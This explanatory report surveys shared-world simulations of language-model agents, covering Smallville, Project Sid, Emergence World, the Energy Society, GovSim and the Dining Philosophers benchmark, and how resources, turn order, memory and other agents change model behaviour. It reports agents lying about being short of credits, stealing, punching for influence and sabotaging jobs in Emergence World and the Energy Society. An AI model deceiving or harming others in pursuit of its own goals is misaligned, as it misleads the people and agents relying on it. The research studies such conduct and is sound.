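# Shared-world simulations of language-model agents: how resource limits, other agents and memory change what the same model does

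## What is a shared-world simulation, and what counts as the same model?

A shared-world simulation is a computer experiment in which several agents, each running on a large language model, act in one simulated environment that all of them can read and change. The environment can be a village, a market, a Minecraft map or a repeated game for two players. The agents act for many rounds or simulated days while a program records what happens. Researchers then change one thing, such as the food supply, the other agents or how much of the past an agent can see, and compare what the same model does.

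The Prisoner's Dilemma is a simple example. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents running on the same model play this game for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, cooperated in 92.1% of its decisions when it could see 2 past rounds, but in only 20.6% when it could see 80. The model's weights, the rules and the payoffs were the same in both cases. Each figure averages only three repeats, but the gap is very wide. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family, cooperated consistently in the same game, so a longer memory does not reduce cooperation in every model.

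### From model to agent

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of numbers, called weights, that a developer sets during training. It takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.7, which is high enough for the same prompt to produce different replies.

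The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function, *f*(*p*) → *a*, from a prompt *p* to an answer *a*. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation only because the software around it adds the earlier turns to every new prompt.

That surrounding software, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, turns a model into an agent by running a loop. It sends the model a prompt describing the agent's situation and available actions, then checks the reply for an action. The reply may contain a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names an operation and its details, such as walking to the town hall or handing five units of food to a neighbour. The model only produces text, so the harness carries out the operation, updates the world state (the program's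 record of positions, resources, rules and past events) and reports the result in the next prompt. A run is one complete play-through of a world from its starting state, and it can repeat this loop thousands of times.

The model's weights don't change during a run, so if an agent acts differently on day ten than on day one, either the text in its prompt has changed or random sampling produced a different result. An agent that has grown wary of a neighbour has some record of the neighbour's conduct in its prompt. If the program deletes every trace of that record, the agent will no longer be wary.

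In this report, "the same model" means identical weights, whatever prompt, tools or persona are used with them. A shopkeeper and a student in a simulated town are the same model if the same weights generate both characters' lines. When Liu and colleagues trained an add-on to the weights of Mistral-7B to make its reasoning more forward-looking, they produced a different model, even though it kept the name and most of the weights. A model's name therefore doesn't reliably identify its weights. Researchers can check the weights of an open model they download, but they have to trust the vendor's version label when they rent a model over the internet.

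### What can change an action

All of this fits into one line:

*action = f(weights, instructions, world state, other agents' acts, remembered history, chance)*

Li and Tao (2026) give a formal version in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*: *a* ~ *P*(· | *o*, *m*; *ℓ*). The action *a* is drawn at random from a policy *P*, which depends on what the agent observes (*o*), its mental state including memory (*m*), and a configuration *ℓ* that combines the saved weights with the prompt template and the tools. The simpler version separates the parts of *ℓ*, because a comparison within one model has to hold the weights fixed while other things vary. It also divides what the agent observes into the state of the world and the actions of others.

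Three of the terms matter most in what follows. Resources and rewards are part of the world state. They include how much food there is, what a move costs, and what happens to an agent that runs out. Company means what the other agents do, which depends on the models they run on. Memory is the part of the past that the harness puts back into the prompt.

Once a run has started, the terms soon become hard to separate. What another agent does in round 10 is part of the remembered history in round 11. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, both players had the longer memory, and it was filled with each other's moves, so the fall to 20.6% is a result for the pair and cannot be attributed to either player alone. Chance has lasting effects too, because one unlucky defection early on stays in the record and affects later prompts. Van Duijn and colleagues note that small variations in one agent's output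 cascade through a group and make results harder to reproduce. Changing the food supply also changes the wording of the prompt, because the agent learns about the supply by reading about it.

The same weights can act differently in different settings simply because the inputs differ. The open question is how much each input matters, and that depends on the weights. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave the players of a Prisoner's Dilemma a score for how similar the other player was to them. In a version with larger gains from cooperation, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma models cooperated close to 100% of the time once the score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. The GPT model did not react to the score at all. Anyone who claims that the setting shapes behaviour more than the model does has to account for cases like this one, where the model determines whether the setting has any effect.

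### From Sugarscape to Smallville and Minecraft

Simulated societies are older than language models. In Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996, agents move over a grid, gather sugar, burn it and die when they run out. Each agent follows a few hand-written rules, but together they produce patterns that no rule specifies, such as an unequal distribution of wealth. These agents do not use natural language and have no background knowledge of the world. If an agent hoards sugar, it does so because of rules someone wrote. Nobody writes such rules for a language model, so the only way to find out how it handles scarce sugar is to test it.

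Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put a language model in the place of the rules. They placed 25 agents in a cartoon town named Smallville, all of them on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, and gave each a paragraph of biography. The model could not take in two days of town life at once, so much of the design concerns what an agent should remember. Everything an agent observes goes into a list in plain English, the memory stream. When the agent has to act, the program scores every entry:

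*score = recency + importance + relevance*

The program scores each memory entry on recency, importance and relevance, and rescales each term to lie between 0 and 1. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the entry. The program prompts the model to rate importance from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the present situation. The highest-scoring entries that fit go into the prompt.

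Two further steps, which Park and colleagues call reflection and planning, build on this list. Whenever the importance marks of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program has the model draw general conclusions from the last 100 entries and adds them to the list. This is reflection. Planning starts with a rough outline of the day and breaks it into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, an agent named Klaus would eat lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00.

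The best-known result comes from a single run in which one agent, Isabella, started with the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. After two simulated days, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party, and five of the twelve invited agents came. Of the seven who stayed away, four told the researchers they were interested but had made no plan to come.

Park and colleagues tested the memory design more carefully by asking 100 people to rank agents' interview answers by believability. On a rating scale from competitive gaming, the full design scored 29.89, a version without reflection 26.88, one without reflection or planning 25.64, and one with no access to the memory stream 21.21. The test shows that stored memories change an agent's answers. It doesn't show how Smallville would have developed without them, because the reduced versions answered from memories that the full design had gathered.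 The researchers also noticed that their agents were too obliging. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even when it didn't suit her. They suspected the cause was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests politely. If so, the behavior came from the model's weights rather than the simulated setting.

*Project Sid* (2024), a technical report from the company Altera, applied the idea to groups of 10 to more than 1,000 agents in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig, craft and build. Each agent had ten modules running in parallel, including ones for memory, talking, setting goals and reading other agents' attitudes. A central controller made decisions based on a condensed version of the modules' output. Without such a controller, an agent might promise somebody a pickaxe and then go exploring instead of providing it.

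In one experiment, Altera gave 30 agents the same personality and the same goal of running an efficient village. Within 20 minutes they had settled into different roles, such as farmer, miner and guard. When Altera removed the social module, the agents' roles became alike and did not last. A second experiment, on taxes, is closest to the later work. A written law required 25 agents to hand over 20% of their goods, three agitators argued for or against the tax, and the agents voted on changes halfway through. In one run with agitators against the tax, the agents voted to cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell from 20% to 9%. When Altera kept the law fixed regardless of the agents' feedback, payments stayed constant. So the agitators affected payments by getting the law changed. Altera ran each condition four times.

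The religion experiment is weaker. In a single run with 500 agents, 20 priests preached Pastafarianism, a parody religion. Altera counted an agent as a convert once it used the words "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", so an agent that used them to mock the religion would also have counted.

Van Duijn and colleagues point out that villages full of farmers and guards are common in the texts these models learned from, so in all such findings the agents may have retrieved a social order rather than invented it. Altera conceded much the same about democracy and money. Failures from 2024 are also weak evidence about what agents can do now, because the models have improved. Altera's agents had no vision, and a group of 49 of them levelled off at about a third of the game's items. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon had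 finished the game by October 2026.

Since then, some worlds have grown very large. Van Duijn and colleagues describe AgentSociety, a simulated city with more than 10,000 agents, and OASIS, a model of social media with up to a million. Others are closer to the older Sugarscape. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), an agent uses 2 units of energy to take a step on the grid and 1 to stand still. It dies when it runs out of energy, but its instructions never tell it to survive. *The Energy Society* (2026) also puts agents under survival pressure, and replaces the elaborate memory of Smallville with a plain log of actions. In small worlds like these, it is much easier to change one thing and see what follows.

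### Three aims

Researchers build such worlds for three different purposes, and a result that serves one may be useless for another.

One purpose of these simulations is to study groups of AI agents for their own sake. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that such groups deserve study separately from both single agents and human society. They define an agent society as having members with their own objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and a large population in sustained contact. In their view, no existing system has all four. Smallville does not meet the requirements for objectives and size. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is large enough, but outsiders cannot tell how much of what its agents post comes from their users' prompts. A two-player game is not a society by this standard, but it can isolate a cause, which is seldom possible in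 a network of thousands.

Another purpose is to predict how agents will behave in real use, where companies leave them running for weeks alongside agents the companies do not control. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for its 15-day experiment, in which the same models behaved differently when they shared a world with other models than when every agent ran the same model.

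The third is to imitate people. Smallville is an example, since it was judged on how believable its agents' human behaviour was, and so are simulations that test a basic income or a hurricane on an artificial population. Li and Tao object that an agent can produce a convincing transcript through the wrong decision process, and *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audits many such simulations for validity. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with people directly, and its results support this concern. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the models did not respond to the change in this way, and several kept cooperating, apparently because of a strong default.

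That is a failure as an imitation of people, but it is a good measurement of the models and useful to anyone who plans to deploy them. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) also puts the question of what social tendencies the models have before the question of whether they can replicate human patterns. The subject here is the first two aims, understanding groups of agents and predicting the behavior of deployed ones. Worlds built to imitate people still supply evidence for both, provided that somebody recorded what the agents did and which model they ran on. Prediction also requires a simulated situation that resembles the job the agents will actually have.

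## How is a shared world built?

Building a shared world mostly means writing the harness, the program around the models. Akkil and colleagues used a platform called Emergence World to run five towns of ten agents for 15 days each. The platform has nearly every part a harness can have.

### World state and observation

Emergence World stores its state in a database, including each agent's position, credits, memories and relationships, and every proposal and vote. The map has more than 40 locations, including homes, shops, a town hall, a public library and a police station. The clock and weather match New York City's, and agents can read live news and search the internet.

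An agent sees only what the program writes into its prompt. In Emergence World, the prompt contains the time and weather, the landmarks, the agent's own needs and unread messages, and a list of the other residents with each one's location and rough wealth bracket. An agent that wants to rob someone can use this list to choose a target and find them.

*Minimal Local Simulation Foundations for LLM- and VLM-Driven Agents* (Hyodo, 2026) describes a much smaller world in which agents see less. It is a grid that runs on an ordinary computer with a small Qwen model. Twenty agents wander around a cafe and a library, and fires break out. Only agents within a certain radius of a fire learn its intensity and distance, and the rest can hear about it only from others. Warnings are therefore useful, which they wouldn't be if every agent could see every fire. Hyodo also keeps opinions out of the prompts.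 An agent in the cafe reads the number of people inside and the capacity but isn't told that the cafe is crowded, so if it leaves, Hyodo hasn't supplied the reason.

### Actions, gates and rules

Agents in Emergence World can act only by calling tools, and there are more than 120. About 30 core tools, for moving, messaging, planning and remembering, are always available. About 40 more, mostly for social contact, appear when an agent's recent reasoning suggests a use for them. Up to 50 others are available only in certain circumstances. For example, an agent can vote only at the town hall, do research only at the library, and accept an invitation only after receiving one. Some joint actions require the other agent's consent.

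These conditions are action gates. The program checks them before it carries out an action, and if one fails, it blocks the action, whatever the agent has argued. Gates also have social side effects, because an agent that wants to vote has to walk to the town hall, where it will run into other agents who came to vote. In Hyodo's grid, an agent can only stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. This makes its behaviour easy to count, but the agent cannot steal or break a law.

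Emergence World instead bans theft only in text. The prompt and the tool's description call stealing a crime, but the program still lets any agent close enough to its victim take up to 10 credits. A rule in a prompt makes the model less likely to pick an action, by an amount that depends on the weights and the rest of the prompt, whereas a gate makes the outcome impossible. The difference grows with the length of a run. Akkil and colleagues logged 70,489 actions across their five worlds, and a model that ignored a rule once in 10,000 actions would have broken it about seven times.

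Akkil and colleagues recommend gates for anything that agents in real use must not do. They cite theoretical work that argues a suitable prompt can draw out any behaviour a model has some chance of producing. In their own town, though, they left theft, assault and arson possible to see which agents would resort to them. If a gate blocked theft, a would-be thief would end the day with the same credits as an honest agent, and researchers could tell them apart only from a log of refused attempts.

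Gates also cover only what a program can check. A program can verify that two agents are in the same place before one speaks to the other, but it has no general way to verify that the speaker is telling the truth. In four of the five worlds, agents claimed to be short of credits when the credit ledger showed they had credits to spend.

Some of the checks in Emergence World lie between the two kinds of rule. Four agents that the residents can't see run parts of the town. One reviews blog posts for quality, and another reviews the code of any new tool residents want to add. A language model makes these judgements, so the outcome is less certain than it is for a test of whether an agent is standing in the library.

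### Turn order and clashing moves

Turn order can change the result as much as a different model can. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses an old computer science puzzle, the Dining Philosophers. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, each holds one fork and nobody can eat, which is a deadlock.

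Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of 30 runs when all five agents acted at once, but never when they acted one at a time. Taking turns also cut the deadlock rate from 76.7% to zero for Llama 4 Maverick and from 25% to zero for GPT-5.2. Agents that chose at random deadlocked in only 13.3% of simultaneous runs, which suggests that the models deadlock because copies of one model tend to make the same choice when they read nearly the same prompt. When agents take turns, each one reads a different situation. Taking turns did not help Claude Opus 4.5, which deadlocked in 55% of simultaneous runs and 60% of turn-based runs. It waited so often that many of its runs hit the 30-step limit, which also counted as deadlock.

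When agents take turns, it matters who goes first. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports an experiment in which four agents, in the roles of consumer advocate, data scientist, regulator and risk manager, took turns assessing each of 5,760 applications. Only the speaking order changed, while the prompts, weights and applications stayed the same. With Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, the approval rate ranged from 36.4% to 97.8% across the 24 possible orders.

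The paper on Emergence World doesn't give the order in which its ten agents act, and the project documents its scheduling separately. The clock runs in real time, so if an agent's energy drains by the clock, a model that takes longer to reply may get fewer turns before the energy runs out. For this reason, Hyodo's companion program, a three-dimensional world for a single agent, separates the model's computing time from simulation time.

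When agents act simultaneously, the program also needs a rule for clashes, such as when two agents each make a valid request for the last seat in a cafe. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared five such rules. One rejects everybody who wants the contested place, and another handles requests in the order they arrive. The other three pick a winner by fixed number, by random ticket or by a priority that rotates. In a test where six agents had to get through a doorway within 24 steps, only 31% of them reached their goal when all contenders were rejected, compared with 90% under random tickets. The other three rules did about as well as the tickets. In another test, four agents had to visit the same spot and return home. They all got stuck under the rejection rule and all finished under each of the other four.

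An advantage of rejecting every competing request is that their order makes no difference. Handling requests as they arrive can make the outcome depend on order. When Chen and colleagues fed the same six moves into the program in all 720 possible orders, one contested situation ended in four different layouts. Choosing the winner by a fixed agent number avoids this problem but favours the same agent every time. DPBench gives a disputed fork to the lowest-numbered philosopher, and a researcher who forgot this might think that agent ate more because it had a better strategy.

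The movers in these doorway tests were simple scripts. Chen and colleagues also examined records of 30 runs with language-model agents. Among the 5,379 proposed actions they could check, no destination was contested, so all five rules would have put the agents in the same places. How a builder settles clashes matters where space or goods are scarce, but may not matter in a town with plenty of room.

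### Memory, energy and credits

Emergence World keeps three main stores of memory for each agent. The program writes a timestamped episodic record of events, actions and conversations, which the agent can search. The agent writes a diary summing up what has happened to it. The third store records the agent's relationship with every other agent, including a label such as rival or best friend, a level of trust and their history. Each agent also has "soul" entries, a few core beliefs that the prompt ranks above everything else.

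What a memory contains depends partly on who writes it. An episodic entry records that an agent's house burned down, while the diary may add a guess about who did it, and later prompts will repeat that guess even if it is wrong. A label can keep a quarrel going long after the quarrel has dropped out of the recent record. Agents can also delete memories and share them with an agent standing nearby, so a researcher can't work out what an agent knows just from how long it has lived. Hyodo's agents have only a short list of recent memories and messages, so they forget quickly, but a researcher can lengthen or shorten the list and see what changes.

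The economy determines what an agent must do to survive. In Emergence World, agents lose energy constantly and die if it reaches zero. They have to go home to recharge, which costs ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three. To earn more, agents meet every few days at a landmark named Victory Arch, where they present their achievements and vote on who deserves a grant. The town's constitution requires evidence with each presentation, such as a blog post or a record of code that ran.

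An agent's survival thus depends partly on the other agents' votes, whereas in a world where food lies on the ground it could do well alone. Here, an agent can work hard and still run out of credits because nobody voted for it, so alliances, campaigning and false claims of poverty can all help it survive.

Agents also have a need for influence, and the incentives for meeting it conflict with the rules. According to the prompt, agents can restore their influence by writing good blog posts, making successful proposals or asserting dominance physically, for example by punching. According to the same passage, physical violence is criminal. A punch may therefore be a response to the advertised reward rather than a sign that the model is aggressive.

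Agents can change the rules by a 70% vote, which means seven votes when there are ten agents. A successful proposal can amend the constitution, redistribute credits, add a tool, create a new agent or remove an existing one, so an agent can be voted out even if it has plenty of energy.

### Messages and records

Agents in Emergence World can speak or whisper to those nearby, address everyone, send text messages, write blogs and post on a public billboard. One of the hidden agents writes a daily newspaper, which gives the town a shared account of events written by one model.

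Messages do little to help agents coordinate if there is no time to reply before acting. In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's dining-philosophers simulation, five agents exchange messages before each simultaneous move. Gemini's deadlock rate was 90% without messages and 86.7% with one round of them. With three rounds, no deadlocks occurred in 20 runs. In a single round, the agents all announce their plans at once, read one another's and then have to move, with no chance to revise the plans and settle who will hold back. In Hyodo's grid, each agent can send one message before anybody moves, and it reaches only neighbours in the same place, so an agent in the library can't warn one outside the door.

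Emergence World logs every action, line of dialogue, memory entry and vote, so researchers can check one record against another. A language model searched the mixed world's log for lies and flagged 28 possible ones. The ledger and other records confirmed 12 of them, and 7 turned out not to be lies.

A good log also lets a researcher rebuild a run step by step. Chen and colleagues replayed twelve scripted runs from their logs without calling a model, and the replays matched the originals at all 156 points where they compared the full state. Such a replay only repeats recorded outcomes, so it can't show what would have happened if one agent had decided differently. That requires calling the model again, and its output may change. A new run also needs the same starting conditions, and Hyodo notes that his grid world has no setting to fix the random starting positions.

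Other researchers need a full description of the program as well as a log, and most publications don't give one. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) checked whether an outsider could rebuild each of 28 published simulations. In 77% of cases, details of how the program assembles the prompt and reads the reply were missing. To find out how much such details matter, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rebuild a published game in which 24 agents try to settle on one of two letters. Most of their variations, such as listing an agent's memories in a different order, made no detectable difference in 20 runs. The exception was how the prompt addressed the model. The original prompt addresses it as an outside observer who predicts a player's move. When Downes and colleagues addressed it as the player instead, the share of runs that settled on the letter M rose from 35% to 100%.

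Emergence World's documentation also has gaps, though its makers published far more than most. The paper's text restricts voting to the town hall, but its table of tools doesn't list this restriction. In one passage, the agents who are present decide a proposal, while the constitution requires 70% of all agents, so the outcome can depend on which rule applies when some agents are absent.

### One turn in Emergence World

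On the first day in the town where every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an agent named Flora proposed a tax, in credits, on agents who did nothing. The platform's rules determine how such a turn proceeds.

The program first reads the database and builds Flora's prompt from scratch. Part of the prompt is the same for every agent, and the rest describes Flora's role, relationships, memories, energy and credits at that moment. Recent conversations that the program hasn't yet summarised follow the prompt. The model replies with a tool call to move Flora to the town hall. The program changes Flora's position in the database and returns the result.

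The tools for proposals become available at the town hall. The model calls one of them with a title, a description and a category, and the program checks the gate and stores the proposal. The program discards everything except tool calls, so nobody will ever read a speech in favour of the tax if the model writes it as ordinary text. Flora would have to use a speaking tool. The model ends the turn by calling a tool with two or three words for Flora's mood.

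A hidden agent, the Town Hall Administrator, then checks that the proposal is clear and doesn't duplicate another. The other agents can vote for it during their own turns. Flora's vote counted automatically and six others voted in favour, which made seven of ten, and the administrator put the tax into effect. All ten agents then had to act in a world with the tax.

### A game master in place of a program

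Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, handles the same steps in words. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) took the idea from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, where one player, the game master, tells the others what their actions lead to. In Concordia a language model plays that part. An agent describes what it wants to do in plain English, and the game master decides what happens, settles clashes between agents and tells each of them what it notices. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, the paper that introduced the library, writes the two central steps in nearly the same form:

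*action:* *a* ~ *p*(· | *f*ᵃ(*z*))

*event:* *e* ~ *p*(· | *f*ᵉ(*z*′), *a*)

Here *p* is the language model, and ~ again stands for a random draw. The agent's current situation is *z*, and *z*′ is the game master's version of the state of the world. The functions *f* turn these into prompts. When an agent in Emergence World walks to the library, the program changes the agent's position, whereas in Concordia the event is a second random draw from the model.

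Using a language model as the game master allows agents to try things that no programmer thought of. If an agent tries to pick a lock, the game master can decide whether it opens, although nobody wrote any code for locks. But the result may be different next time, and it reflects what the model has learned about how stories about locks usually go. If a researcher switches both the agents and the game master to a new model and burglaries double, the new agents may be attempting more burglaries, or the new game master may be letting more attempts to pick locks succeed.

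Vezhnevets and colleagues limit this with "grounded variables", such as money in a simulated economy. The game master records every payment and may refuse one that an agent can't afford. Builders can also write parts of the game master as ordinary code. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version in which builders assemble the game master from interchangeable parts. They can choose anything from free invention to fixed rules, and whether agents act at the same time, in turn or whenever they like.

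### Richness and attribution

The main reason to build a rich world is that agents can do things in it that nobody planned for, but the richness also gives every result more possible causes. If crime rises on day ten in Emergence World, the cause could be hunger, a new law, an old grudge, a newspaper article or that day's real news. Akkil and colleagues accept that live data makes it impossible to trace long-term behaviour to one internal cause. They can switch the live data off, and they don't claim that the models caused the differences between their worlds.

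Vezhnevets and colleagues advise builders to make as few modelling choices as possible, and to keep those general. A small world makes this advice easier to follow and the results easier to repeat. But the results may apply only to that world. For example, agents in a simulation may have to share five forks, which is not a task anyone deploys them to do.

Even in a small world, changing the number of agents can also change how hard the task is. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari seated ten philosophers instead of five, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10%. Deadlock also became rarer among agents that chose at random and couldn't coordinate at all, so the drop doesn't show that Gemini coordinates better in larger groups. A full deadlock requires every philosopher to hold exactly one fork, which is less likely at a bigger table.

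## How do resource limits and rewards change what agents do?

A smaller food supply can change a simulation's result without changing how any agent behaves, because an agent with no energy left drops out of the run whatever it would have chosen next. A resource limit may also change what agents choose while they are still active, and only this change in choices is evidence about the model. Researchers tend to report both as the effect of scarcity, and separating them usually takes some arithmetic.

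### Paying for every token

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (July 2026) make agents pay for thinking. Each agent spends energy on every token it generates and shuts down when it has none left. Only a donation from another agent can restart it. The five agents run on five small open models. Gemma4-E4B, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B and Qwen3.5-4B count as size 4, roughly four billion weights, while Qwen3-8B counts as size 8 and Qwen3.5-9B as size 9. One call to a model costs

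*C = k · T · Sᵅ*

where *T* is the number of tokens the model generates, including its reasoning, and *S* is its size. The constant *k* is 0.015, and *α* is 0.5, which means taking the square root of the size. A thousand tokens therefore cost a size-4 model 0.015 × 1,000 × 2 = 30 energy, and the size-9 model 0.015 × 1,000 × 3 = 45.

Agents earn energy by doing jobs, which are multiple-choice exam questions. Each round offers four easy, four medium and four hard jobs. A correct answer earns 200, 500 or 800 energy, depending on difficulty, and a wrong answer earns nothing. If several agents solve the same job, they split the reward. Every round opens with a discussion in which each agent recommends an action for every agent, including itself. Each agent then decides separately whether to attempt a job, donate energy or sit idle and lose 10 energy. A run lasts up to 30 rounds, and Hansen and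 colleagues ran each condition five times.

At these rates, one easy job covers about 6,700 tokens from a small model or 4,400 from the largest. That was enough for all three small models to stay active for all 30 rounds of every run in the competitive condition, where each agent's goal was to maximize its own energy. Qwen3-8B lasted 14.0 rounds on average and Qwen3.5-9B lasted 5.2.

This gap comes more from the number of tokens each model wrote than from the size penalty. Qwen3.5-9B used 451 energy a round and the Gemma agent used 127. Dividing by the energy used per token gives about 10,000 tokens a round for Qwen and 4,200 for Gemma. Qwen, the larger model, used about 50% more energy per token.

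Hansen and colleagues then removed the size penalty by setting *α* to zero, and all five agents stayed active to the end. Every agent now used 15 energy per thousand tokens, half the earlier rate for the small models and a third of it for the largest. The agents hardly changed how much they wrote. The same division gives about 10,200 tokens a round for Qwen3.5-9B and 4,400 for Gemma, close to the earlier figures, and the other three agents show the same pattern. Although the prompt stated the rate, the largest model wrote no less when its rate was three times as high. Its rise from 5.2 to 30 active rounds therefore came almost entirely from the lower rate.

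### One sentence about the goal

Changing the agents' goal affected their behavior even though the prices, jobs and rewards stayed the same. In the cooperative condition, the prompt told agents to maximize the total energy of all agents combined. The Gemma agent, which had never donated in the competitive condition, spent 29% of its actions on donations. Three of the others spent 3%, 9% and 13%, and Qwen3.5-9B never donated.

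The two larger models received 59 donations over the five runs, while no other agent received more than three. As a result, they stayed active longer, averaging 19.2 and 10.4 rounds. The Gemma agent, which had never shut down before, did so in two of the five runs.

The agents chose to donate, but this was a poor choice given the goal. A donation leaves the group's total energy unchanged, and it increases that total later only if the recipient earns more than it spends. Qwen3.5-9B earned 0.36 energy for every unit it spent, so each revival lowered the group's total. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the donors were trying to preserve the group's capacity to earn. The models may also tend to help an agent in trouble, since none donated in the variant where no agent shut down.

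The other variants each change one part of the baseline. These are averages for the competitive condition:

| Variant | Active rounds, Qwen3-8B | Active rounds, Qwen3.5-9B | Job collisions per run | Hard jobs as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.0 | 5.2 | 12.8 | 38.1% |
| No size penalty | 30.0 | 30.0 | 19.2 | 38.0% |
| No discussion | 27.2 | 15.6 | 21.0 | 20.0% |
| No memory | 15.2 | 12.6 | little change | 56.6% |
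| Six jobs instead of twelve | 9.2 | 7.2 | 17.2 | 32.8% |

A collision means that several agents picked the same job. Without the discussion, collisions rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run, and in the cooperative condition from 8.6 to 21.4. The agents evidently use the recommendations to avoid picking the same jobs. But part of the rise came from having more agents choose from the same list. Talking uses a lot of energy, and without it Qwen3.5-9B's use fell from 451 to 223 a round. Both large models therefore stayed active longer. When all five agents stayed active in the variant without a size penalty, there were 19.2 collisions even though they could talk.

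The effect of memory looks more like a real change in choices. Agents that couldn't see past rounds chose hard jobs in 56.6% of their attempts, although the rewards and prices hadn't changed. They had no record of their earlier failures to discourage them. Choosing hard jobs sometimes went badly, and even the Gemma agent shut down in one competitive run.

With half as many jobs, the small models again stayed active throughout in the competitive condition, although Hansen and colleagues had expected agents to struggle. Six jobs were still enough for five agents, and together the jobs were worth 3,000 energy a round, far more than the roughly 340 that the three small models used between them. In the cooperative condition, where donations reduced its reserves, the Gemma agent shut down in three of five runs.

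Hansen and colleagues let agents spend 10 energy to sabotage a job, which made it worthless to anyone who attempted it. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times, and only when competing. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of goodwill, because sabotage uses up an agent's action for the round and earns nothing, and the goal was to have a lot of energy, not more than the others. Agents were a little more self-serving in the discussion, where they had less to lose. In the competitive condition, they more often steered several others towards the same job while staying away from it themselves, and some asked for donations.

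### A lake that five agents share

Unlike the supply of jobs in the Energy Society, the supply of fish in a fishery depends on how many the agents took earlier, because only the fish left behind can breed. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation built around this problem. Five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, the program carries them out together and makes them public, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery is finished. A run lasts at most twelve months.

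The largest total catch that won't shrink next month's stock is

*f(t)* = the largest *x* for which 2 × (*h(t)* − *x*) ≥ *h(t)*

where *h(t)* is the stock at the start of the month. For a full lake this gives 50 tons, or 10 for each agent. If each takes 15 instead, 25 tons remain and double to 50, and the safe catch next month is only 5 tons each. If each takes 20, the lake is empty after one month. Nothing in these rules forces a collapse.

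Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on a simulated fishery and two versions with the same mathematics, a pasture and a polluted river. Most of the models caused the shared resource to collapse. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all twelve months in 53.3% of its runs. Many smaller models, such as Llama-3-8B, never got past the first month.

Poor arithmetic may explain the agents' overuse of the stock better than greed does. In separate tests, Piatti and colleagues asked each model to choose a sustainable catch on its own. Scores on these questions accounted for 92% of the differences between models in average survival time. Agents also lasted four months longer on average when the researchers added a line to their memory stating that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. Piatti and colleagues present this as a form of moral reasoning, in which one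 asks what would happen if everybody did the same. But the line also gives agents the sustainable limit, which many of the models had miscalculated, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the moral idea or the number made the difference.

Among the four best models, agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the resource by 22% compared with those that could. When a newcomer told to maximize its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

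These results describe models from 2023 and 2024. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for all twelve months without any hint. GPT-4o-mini failed in the first month because each agent took exactly 20 tons, which split all the fish equally and left none to breed. With the hint, it also lasted twelve months.

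Curvo and colleagues also replaced the shared resource with a nuisance, trash that housemates have to clear away before the house becomes unliveable. The mathematics stayed the same, but GPT-4o-mini and most of the other models that had emptied the lake lasted the full year. They compare this to loss aversion, the human tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They also noticed that agents discussed taking turns, which never happened at the lake. Texts about shared houses often mention cleaning rotas, so the models may have had a ready-made solution for the house but not for the lake.

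*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026) describes a later version that adds hunger. Each of the five agents must have 7 units of fish a round, from its catch or its savings, or it drops out for good, so the group needs 35 units a round. The first lake has a steady capacity of 100 and can supply 50 units a round. In the second, capacity shrinks to 65, and the supply over the whole run just matches the group's needs. In the third, capacity shrinks to 56, which leaves a sustainable catch of 28 units a round, enough for four agents.

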